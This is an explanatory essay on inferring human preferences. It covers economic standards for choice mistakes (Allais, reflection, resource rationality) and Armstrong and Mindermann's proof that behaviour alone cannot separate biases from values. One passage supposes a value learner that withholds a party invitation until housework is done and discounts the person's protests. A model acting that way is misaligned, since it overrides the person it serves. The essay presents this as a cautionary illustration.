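The third case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. A person first chooses between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage laid out the prizes as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

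| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose 1 and 4. They take the certain half million in the first pair, but in the second they give up one percentage point of probability for a much larger prize. No expected utility maximiser could do this. Let *u* be the value the person puts on each prize, with *u*(nothing) = 0. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

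$$u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) + 0.89\,u(500{,}000)$$

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(500,000) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000),$$

which is exactly the condition for preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4. The choices violate the independence axiom, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Here the shared result is whatever tickets 12 to 100 pay. The Stanford students who bet on a football game broke the same axiom when Tversky and Kahneman removed a $10 payment common to both options.

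### Inconsistency

Under the oldest standard, a violation of the axioms of consistent choice is a mistake. Besides independence, these axioms include transitivity: a person who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. This standard is attractive because a researcher can apply it without any opinion about what people ought to want, since it allows any values as long as the choices are consistent. It is most convincing when one option is plainly better. Infante and colleagues accept, for example, that households who pay more than they need to for identical energy have probably made a mistake, because we can safely assume that they prefer lower prices.

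Usually, though, the axioms show only that two choices conflict, not which one is wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

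Savage faced the same difficulty. He had chosen gambles 1 and 4, which contradicted his own theory. He then saw that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles in each pair, so both choices come down to whether he would exchange $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the money, and concluded that preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 had been an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had added a third choice to two conflicting ones and used it to settle the conflict. This was reasonable, but another person could start from the same conflict and decide that the error was choosing the certain $500,000.

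Someone could also deny that the choices were an error. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 may feel much worse than winning nothing on a long shot. If these are different outcomes, gambles 2 and 4 do not share a bad result and the contradiction disappears. A researcher must therefore decide which outcomes count as the same before finding an inconsistency, and the axioms do not specify this.

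### What people take back

Savage's change of mind suggests that a choice is a mistake if the person would revise it after seeing what it implies. Slovic and Tversky tried this standard with the independence axiom in 1974, and many of their participants kept violating the axiom after reading an argument for it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a fuller test in which every decision could affect what participants earned:

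1. Participants saw rules of choice, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether the computer should follow it on their behalf or let them choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms. Another six were deliberately unappealing opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". The remaining six were meaningless.
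2. They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked these from earlier experiments in which people had often violated the axioms.
3. Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule they had selected, the computer showed them the rule and the choices side by side. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. On average, about 85% of them selected each axiom and about 10% selected each opposite. Selecting an axiom did not help them to follow it. Those who had selected one broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Nielsen and Rehbeck later repeated the test for independence with 500 people online. The table shows what people did about the conflicts:

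| Rule they had selected and broken | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

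Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% in the first row as mistakes in the original choices. The laboratory comparison with the opposites supports this interpretation, because people who only wanted to please the experimenter would have changed their choices to fit the opposites just as often. The evidence is weaker for independence, the axiom that matters for the Allais choices, because participants changed their choices in only a third of the conflicts and left almost half unresolved. Some may have been tired. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants a dollar to choose for themselves, which led more of them to select rules, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

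The online results are a problem for the standard itself. People revised their choices to fit independence exactly as often as to fit its opposite, a rule designed to be unattractive. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers online. If so, a revision by an inattentive person is poor evidence of what that person wants.

They also gave the online participants a test of how carefully they reason. People with below-average scores resolved conflicts with independence by changing their choices (36%) more often than by dropping the axiom (17%). People with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). The more careful people therefore sided with the axiom less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if violating independence were simply a failure to think.

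How researchers present the conflict could matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both experimental approaches tried so far involve some "education" or "preaching". A learner that asked its user to reconsider would also have to explain the conflict, and its explanation could influence the user's answer.

### What people would choose if nothing got in the way

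Another standard uses the person's own choices, except those made in bad conditions. Infante and colleagues describe a version by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It separates the options from the "ancillary conditions" in which a person chooses, such as where each dish stands on a cafeteria counter. If someone prefers one option to another in every condition, an economist can rely on that preference. If the preference changes with the conditions, the economist discards choices made where something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. If the remaining choices conflict, the method does not rank the options.

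This standard is easiest to defend when people's choices rest on false beliefs. Some employees in Handel and Kolstad's study wrongly thought that one health plan gave access to more doctors. It is hard to object to discarding their choices and relying on those of informed employees.

Other conditions, such as hunger, are more controversial. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. Hunger may have impaired their judgement, or it may have reminded them what being hungry is like. Our conclusion about what the workers want depends largely on which condition we treat as the impairment. If we discard the late-afternoon choices, they appear to like apples more, and if we discard the after-lunch choices,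 they appear to like chocolate bars more.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a correction that ranks every option. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the loss aversion and replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities. This leaves an ordinary expected utility function, which the doctor maximises.

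A value learner could do the same with the laboratory estimates. For the even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, the 1992 parameters gave a total of −24.2. Without loss aversion and probability weighting, the total is

$$0.5 \times 82.2 - 0.5 \times 57.5 = +12.3,$$

so the learner would accept the gamble on behalf of a person who refuses it.

The same correction can lead to different Allais choices from the ones Savage settled on. Let *r* be the value of $2,500,000 to the person divided by the value of $500,000. Under expected utility, a person prefers gambles 1 and 3 if *r* is below 1.1, and gambles 2 and 4 if *r* is above 1.1. Under the 1992 weighting curve, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.088 to the decision weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009, so anyone with *r* between about 1.05 and 1.47 chooses gambles 1 and 4. Removing the curve moves people in this range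 with *r* below 1.1 to gambles 1 and 3, as Savage decided for himself. But it moves those above 1.1, which is most of the range, to gambles 2 and 4, so they give up the certain $500,000 that Savage kept.

Infante and colleagues object that this method assumes an error without finding one. People who face the Allais choices are told the probabilities. If they were told that an event is 1% likely and then asked how likely it is, they would presumably answer 1%. They choose as if they had the probabilities wrong, but this does not show that they do.

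### Limited minds in real environments

All these standards ignore the cost of thinking. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths compare people with the best that a mind of limited capacity could do, which they call resource rationality. If *h* is a way of reaching a decision, the best one is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the resulting choice} \mid h] - \text{cost of the time and effort } h \text{ takes}\right)$$

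A person who uses *h\** has made no mistake in this sense, even if the choice turns out worse than one made with unlimited thought. In anchoring, for example, someone estimates a quantity by starting from a suggested number and adjusting it step by step. If they stop when another step is no longer worth the effort, their estimate will still be too close to the suggested number, but they were right to stop there.

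With this approach, a learner can derive the form of a bias from the effort that thinking takes. But nobody can observe that effort directly, and a researcher who is free to assume any amount of it could make almost any behaviour look optimal. A learner should also not treat a resource-rational choice as proof of what the person values. Someone who takes the first acceptable flight to save an hour of searching may be behaving sensibly, but would still rather have the cheaper flight that a computer could find in a second.

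Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it. He has long argued that simple rules can outperform complex calculations when information is scarce, because a rule that ignores most of the data cannot be misled by the noise in what it ignores. Infante and colleagues cite his and Daniel Goldstein's complaint that psychologists treat such rules as "poor surrogates for optimal procedures". The rule of thumb may make stronger chess players blunder in a few unusual endings, but by Gigerenzer's standard they were sensible to adopt it if it wins them many more games than it loses.

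As in the studies of judges, though, a researcher can measure success only by assuming what the person was trying to achieve. A value learner watching someone leave for a party does not know whether success would mean a clean house or an evening with a friend.

### Are risk preferences just arithmetic errors?

If people refuse good gambles because they struggle to work out what the gambles are worth, their refusals look more like mistakes than tastes. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests for this difficulty by asking participants to value lotteries and "mirrors" of those lotteries. Each lottery is described as 100 boxes of money, and the experimenter opens one at random and pays out its contents. The mirror has the same boxes, but the experimenter opens all of them and pays the total divided by 100. If 10 boxes hold $25 each and the rest are empty, the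 lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror pays exactly $2.50. The mirror involves no risk, so a person who values it at $4 is making a mistake rather than expressing a taste for risk.

Oprea found the patterns of prospect theory in both lotteries and mirrors. Participants overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued mirrors of likely ones, as if they were weighting probabilities, though mirrors involve none. They also showed apparent loss aversion where they could not lose. People who made these errors with mirrors tended to show the same patterns with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of the task.

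Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of the participants made at least one error on questions that checked their understanding of the instructions. These participants chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or close to the correct amount, while the median valuation of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. On this account, many of the people who misvalued mirrors thought they were valuing lotteries.

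In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants made far fewer errors as they went through them. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among people who answered every question correctly, the average valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, on every task in his main analysis. About three quarters of this group's errors on mirrors went in that direction. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained strong in this group.

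Both sides may be right about the data, because large errors by a minority can shift the mean without moving the median much. The typical participant who understood the instructions valued mirrors about correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts, so difficulty averaging the boxes cannot explain that person's choices about risk. A minority seems to have made similar errors in both tasks. The experiment therefore shows that prospect-theory patterns can arise without any taste for or against risk, but not that they usually do. As Oprea notes in *Reply to Data Colada*, prospect theory is a description of choices, and researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes.

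The mirrors may be more useful to a value learner for testing individuals than for drawing a conclusion about everyone. If a person values a mirror correctly but rejects the matching lottery, the learner has some reason to treat the rejection as a preference. If the person gets both wrong in the same way, the learner has better grounds for a correction.

### Is there a rational self to recover?

Many of these corrections assume that the person has consistent preferences underneath the errors. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to recover them "preference purification", and argue that it depends on an imaginary inner rational agent. This agent reasons perfectly, but ordinary psychology distorts its decisions before the person acts on them. Psychologists have found mechanisms behind many of the supposed distortions, but Infante and colleagues know of no mechanism that would produce the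 consistent preferences.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who chooses whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They then imagine Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but the same feelings. This SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake. He may still find that neither is better, all things considered, because nothing guarantees a formula for weighing health against pleasure. If he then takes the more prominent one, he has not reasoned badly. So even with all his errors removed, Joe may still choose by position and have no hidden preference to find.

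The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, replied that it needs no inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it straight afterwards. Her concern, knowledge and regret are real features of her psychology, and together they show that she would avoid the binges if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that the example makes sense only if we assume the inner agent.

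Hausman's example seems convincing because most of the woman's attitudes point the same way. We could generalise it by defining a person's corrected preferences as those they would have if their attitudes were consistent and otherwise changed as little as possible. This definition relies on comparing attitudes with each other and makes no claim about a hidden mechanism. But it gives no single answer when two changes are equally small. Savage could have restored consistency by changing either of his Allais choices, and Joe could restore it by settling on either cake or fruit.

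Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice they call regularisation, in which an economist adjusts somebody's preferences to fit a model without claiming to have discovered what the person really wants. Similarly, a model of unemployment may give a single home address to a worker who has two. This is harmless in a model that is only used for description, but a value learner acts on its estimate. If a convention for tidying data leads it to record that Joe prefers fruit, it might remove the cake from his kitchen for no reason he would recognise. Recording that Joe has no preference between cake and fruit would be more accurate and would leave him free to choose.

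### What each standard commits a learner to

The standards give different verdicts on the party, the refused gamble and the Allais choices:

| Standard | Going to the party | Refusing the gamble | Choosing gambles 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No mistake from one evening, since the invitation changed the options | No mistake on its own, since a person can value extra money less and less | A mistake in one of the two choices |
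| Revision on reflection | A mistake if the person takes it back when they think it over | A mistake only for those who would change their answer | A mistake for some: people revised a third of independence violations in the laboratory |
| Informed, unimpaired choice | A mistake if temptation counts as an impairment | No mistake if the person knows the odds, unless loss aversion counts as an impairment | No mistake if the person understands the odds, unless probability weighting counts as an impairment |
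| Best use of limited thought | A mistake if a moment's more thought would have been worth it | Possibly sensible for small sums, where careful thought costs more than it gains | Unlikely to be excused, since the prizes justify a lot of thought |
| Success in the environment | Depends on whether housework or friendship counts as success | Costly as a habit: 25 per gamble on average | Hard to judge, because such choices almost never come up |

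If a learner uses consistency as its standard, the reward function it infers must obey the axioms. That function cannot represent someone who values certainty for its own sake, unless the designers describe outcomes in enough detail to include the pain of having turned down a sure thing. The learner also needs a rule for deciding which of two conflicting choices to discard.

Relying on reflection means trusting a person's later judgement over their earlier one. The morning after the party, they may regret the unwashed dishes, and a month later be glad they went. The learner has to decide which judgement counts, and whether its own questions prompted the regret.

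Under the standard of informed choice, the learner needs a list of impairments, and whoever writes it strongly influences the result. If the list includes excitement at seeing a friend, the learner will infer that the person wanted to clean. It might then withhold the next invitation until the housework is done and give little weight to the person's protests, because they too come from someone excited about a party.

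Resource rationality requires an estimate of how much time and effort thinking takes this particular person, and Gigerenzer's standard requires a measure of success. A learner with a complete measure of success in life would not have to infer the person's values. The learner can therefore apply Gigerenzer's standard only to the parts of a task where the goal is agreed, such as arriving safely when someone drives to a party.

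The learner cannot determine which standard is right by observing more behaviour, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann prove, but in some cases it may not need to. Paying more for identical energy is a mistake under nearly any of these standards, unless finding the cheaper tariff would take more effort than the saving is worth. A learner can correct that kind of error with little controversy. When whether a choice is a mistake depends on the standard, as it does for the party, correcting it imposes the designers' view of how the person should live.

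## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a value

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of behavioural data would show a learner which choices were mistakes, so designers cannot avoid choosing a standard of error by collecting more data. They imagine a learner that knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's whole policy π, so it can predict what the person will do in any situation and would learn nothing from more observation. The learner still has to divide π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. Every pair with *p(R) = π* fits the behaviour exactly, and they call such pairs compatible.

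### Any values fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p(R) = π*. The proof takes one line: let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Because this planner works with every *R*, the behaviour does not rule out any *R*.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had already classified the milder ambiguities that arise when a person chooses optimally. Some are unavoidable but superficial, since multiplying every reward by ten changes no choice. Others arise because the learner has seen the person in too few environments, and more environments remove them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a learner can identify the reward function of a fully rational person if it can design the person's tasks.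 This remedy fails when the planner is unknown, because an invented planner can fit the person's behaviour on the new tasks as well as on the old ones.

Consider a person who takes cake instead of fruit at every lunch. A sensible explanation might be present bias. Suppose the cake is worth 1 to them at once, the fruit is worth 1.2 in later health, and going without is worth 0. With the average present bias that laboratory studies found for rewards other than money, they multiply the later benefit by 0.75. The fruit then counts for only 0.9, so they take the cake. At least five other explanations predict exactly the same lunches:

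| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How the person chooses | What a machine serving these values would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 1 | 1.2 | Multiplies later rewards by 0.75, then takes the best | Serve fruit |
| Plain taste | 1 | 0.5 | Takes the best | Serve cake |
| Present bias with signs reversed | −1 | −1.2 | Reverses every value, then chooses as in the first row | Serve neither |
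| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the values are | Anything |
| A reward for doing what they did | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Do exactly what the person does |
| The same with signs reversed | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Do anything the person would not |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. To write them down for any policy, let *R_π* be the reward function that pays 1 for the action π takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Let *p_g* be the greedy planner, which picks the highest immediate reward, and let *p_π* be the planner that always produces π. The negative of a planner is defined by *(−p)(R) = p(−R)*. The three degenerate pairs are then

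$$(p_\pi,\,0), \qquad (p_g,\,R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g,\,-R_\pi).$$

At lunch, the second pair looks much like a simple preference for cake. But *R_π* also rewards the person for burning the toast and for leaving their umbrella at home in the rain, so under this explanation they have never made a mistake.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the methods economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Both fields arrive at the formula for choice probabilities used in the Boltzmann-rational model. But the economists assume that the person always picks the best option, and that choices look random only because the researcher cannot see everything the person sees. If a person picks the apparently worse option 27% of the time, those choices could be mistakes or good decisions made for reasons the observer missed.

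### How costly a wrong explanation can be

The regret of a policy π under a reward function *R* is the value lost by following π instead of the best policy for *R*:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)$$

Here *V\*_R(s)* is the highest total reward the machine could expect from state *s*, and *V^π_R(s)* is what it can expect if it follows π. If behaviour leaves every reward function possible, then whatever policy the machine follows,

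$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

There is always some reward function under which the machine loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward.

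The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose that under *R* the best policy earns *M*, the worst earns *m*, and the machine's policy earns *G*. The machine's regret is then *M − G*. If the true reward function is −*R*, the best policy earns −*m* and the machine earns −*G*, so its regret is *G − m*. The two regrets add up to *M − m* whatever the machine does, so at least one of them is (*M − m*)/2 or more. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap between *M* and *m* gives the bound.

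*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar result with a world of two states. One possible reward function rewards being in the first state, and the other rewards being in the second. Without information about which function is correct, a machine can do no better than alternate between the states, and it loses half the attainable value whichever one is correct.

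These are worst cases. A machine with good reason to think one reward function more probable than its negative can expect to do much better. But it cannot get that reason from the behaviour. In the Bayesian version of IRL, the likelihood of a policy is a sum over planners,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and the learner cannot calculate it without *P(p)*, which is a prior opinion about how people make decisions.

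### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not eliminate a planner that ignores all rewards. The same preference works well in science, where the data also fit endless explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, but a physicist who picks the simplest usually predicts the next measurement well.

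Kolmogorov complexity measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain them. The length also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, translating from one to the other adds at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large for some pairs. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of one person's behaviour is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long.

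To exclude rigged languages like this one, they list six basic operations that a reasonable language should express briefly:

1. Attach the zero reward function to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy.
4. Reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function.
5. Turn a policy into the planner that always produces it.
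6. Turn a policy into the reward function that pays for following it.

Chaining these operations converts any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. A language is *c*-reasonable if none of these conversions, including the sign reversal by itself, adds more than *c* to the length of the shortest program. Two results follow, where *K* stands for complexity.

Proposition 7 says that all three degenerate pairs are within *c* of the simplest compatible pair. For the planner that ignores rewards,

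$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; \min_{p(R) = \pi} K(p, R) + c.$$

The shortest program for any compatible pair can be extended in two steps. The first applies the pair's planner to its reward function to get π, and the second builds a planner that produces π whatever the reward function. Each step adds little code, so the new program is barely longer than the original.

Proposition 8 says that reversing both signs hardly changes the complexity of any compatible pair:

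$$\left|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)\right| \le c$$

A preference for simpler explanations therefore cannot reliably distinguish a parent who loves their children and is sometimes careless from one who hates them and fails to harm them, when both behave in exactly the same way.

Explanations whose complexities are within *c* of each other can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits would favour the shorter one by about a million to one. A learner could therefore become very confident about which sign is right. But that confidence might come only from whether the language's designers wrote their optimisation routines to maximise rewards or minimise costs, which is not evidence about the person.

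Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other ways of measuring simplicity. Counting running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three standard cases. But a mixture could pass this test, such as a planner that ignores rewards on weekdays and greedily follows *R_π* at weekends.

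Machine learning mostly uses rougher preferences for simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity. In a note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to these other methods. Shah still considers it suggestive, and has some experimental evidence. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he described training a planner and a reward function together solely to reproduce simulated behaviour. Optimising the resulting reward function earned about zero on average, the same as optimising a random one would.

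### What is proved and what is only argued

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the minimum complexity. It doesn't rule out that the sensible explanation is also close to the minimum, or even the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is neither, but they offer this as a conjecture (their Conjecture 9), with three arguments for it.

Human judgements of rationality are more complicated than they feel. A planner that includes anchoring has to specify why the effect on prices seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for this particular person, so a sensible planner takes a long description. But a complete description of the person's behaviour is also long, because it has to reproduce every anchored price. The conjecture is about how much more description a sensible planner and reward function need than the behaviour alone.

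Their second argument is that even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make further choices to decide which parts of it are mistakes, and people make those choices differently. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about the Allais gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair also determines how much value the person loses to error in every state. This loss is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since it is zero everywhere for the first two and constant for the third. If no short program can calculate the losses from the policy, a program for the sensible pair has to contain extra information, but nobody has shown that no such short program exists.

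The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour. This is weak evidence, because people also took thousands of years to find simple laws of motion.

A value learner cannot rely on simplicity just because physicists do. Physics allows a similar construction, in which an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens explain the history of the universe. But a physicist who picks the wrong law will sooner or later make a wrong prediction, whereas all compatible pairs make the same predictions about the person forever. They differ only in what a machine should do for the person, and no observation of the person's behaviour can test that.

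So the conjecture is plausible but unproven. Even if it is false, a simplicity prior would not be enough to identify the sensible explanation, because Proposition 8 does not depend on the conjecture. If that explanation turned out to be the simplest, its mirror image would still be about as simple.

### Speech and brain data

A person who always takes the cake may also say that they regret it. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the complete policy already includes everything the person would say, and the statement cannot by itself establish present bias. It also fits a model that combines a greedy planner with a reward for doing exactly what was done. Under that model, the person wanted to say those words. To use the statement as evidence about values, the learner has to assume that the person is sincere and knows their own mind. Both assumptions are often reasonable, but they cannot be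 derived from the policy.

Looking inside a person's head could provide information that their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to like her, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards, and be trying to lose to him. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money.

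However, this works only if we know that the quantity in her procedure represents her chance of winning. In a program, we may be able to learn this from a variable's name, but neurons aren't labelled, so somebody would first have to establish what each pattern of activity means.

Armstrong's informal version has an example in which even a complete and labelled procedure is not enough to determine what an agent wants. The agent's entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips it again. The agent may want the first button pressed and be coerced by the switch, or want the second pressed and be freed by it. Or the switch may change what the agent wants. For a human, the equivalent of the switch could be an advertisement, a drug or a persuasive friend.

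### How people read one another

People seem to solve this problem every day. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we routinely infer goals even from actions that fail, which allows us to help. For example, someone who sees a stranger pull at a door marked "push" infers that the stranger wants to get in.

The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are plausible or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, people might assume that others usually do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random, which rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the one that minimises them. Most people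 make similar assumptions, so they reach similar conclusions and barely notice that they assumed anything.

This reply seems right, and it makes the theorem less bleak, because the assumptions exist and designers can use their own. A team that trains a clickbait filter has to label examples of things people click on but don't really want to see. Each label separates behaviour from preference, based on the team's own sense of what people want. But people can agree with each other and still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and a learner that copies our assumptions could copy those blind spots too.

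People disagree about how many assumptions would be enough. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that a few obvious ones would do. In their example, someone uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, and this choice already rules out a large class of reward functions. Armstrong answered that excluding particular reward functions is easy, but that many wrong ones would remain, and that a designer who kept adding exclusions would end up writing the correct one by hand. Neither of them tested this. Armstrong added that he wanted to keep IRL and find the assumptions that would make it work.

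### Christiano's "easy" problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any possible sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that human wants. Christiano considers this far from solved, even for a human making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

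Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning normally improves by making models more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a human also predicts the human's mistakes, so a machine that acts on its predictions will imitate the human and never do better. Maximising *R_π*, the reward in the greedy explanation, also leads to imitation. To outperform people at achieving their own goals, a machine has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". But accuracy is not enough to identify a good error model, because a bad one can predict behaviour equally well.

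He doubts that a complete list of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive scientists might also reply that the question is not well defined. If we ask what the human brain is optimised for, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

Christiano thinks a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks in which people behave roughly rationally. He expects IRL to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. One practical reason is that the designers of a driving system can state most of the normative assumptions in advance (people want to arrive, and they don't want to crash), and few passengers would object. A city's residents, however, disagree about the assumptions needed to design it.

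### What later proofs add

Later work has examined how much a learner can infer under particular assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under each of the behavioural models common in IRL. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still improving. If the learner assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can infer the preferred action in each state but in general nothing about how the other actions compare. If it makes the stronger assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational, it can bound its error on the whole reward function. It gets this extra information from the person's mistakes, so the inference is only as reliable as the assumption about how people make them.

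*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives the general argument. Suppose two possible worlds produce identical records of a person's behaviour, but the person would want a different action in each. Any procedure that uses only the records gives the same answers in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More records of the same kind could not tell the worlds apart, but a reliable statement from the person, an experiment or a justified restriction on the possible worlds could.

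Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, apply this to a particular bias. A user repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and gradually learns which succeed more often. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it appears to succeed with probability

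$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu).$$

If *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 60% and 20% of the time will seem to succeed 80% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those higher rates would make each choice with the same probability as the biased user, provided both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user is biased. An observer who also knew the true success rates might be able to tell, so this result applies to a learner with less information than Armstrong and Mindermann's.

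Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. In their model, the more a user with this bias believes in an option, the more likely they are to overlook its failures. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user eventually abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough for any desired error rate. The same test can fail for the simpler bias. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening is still an open question.

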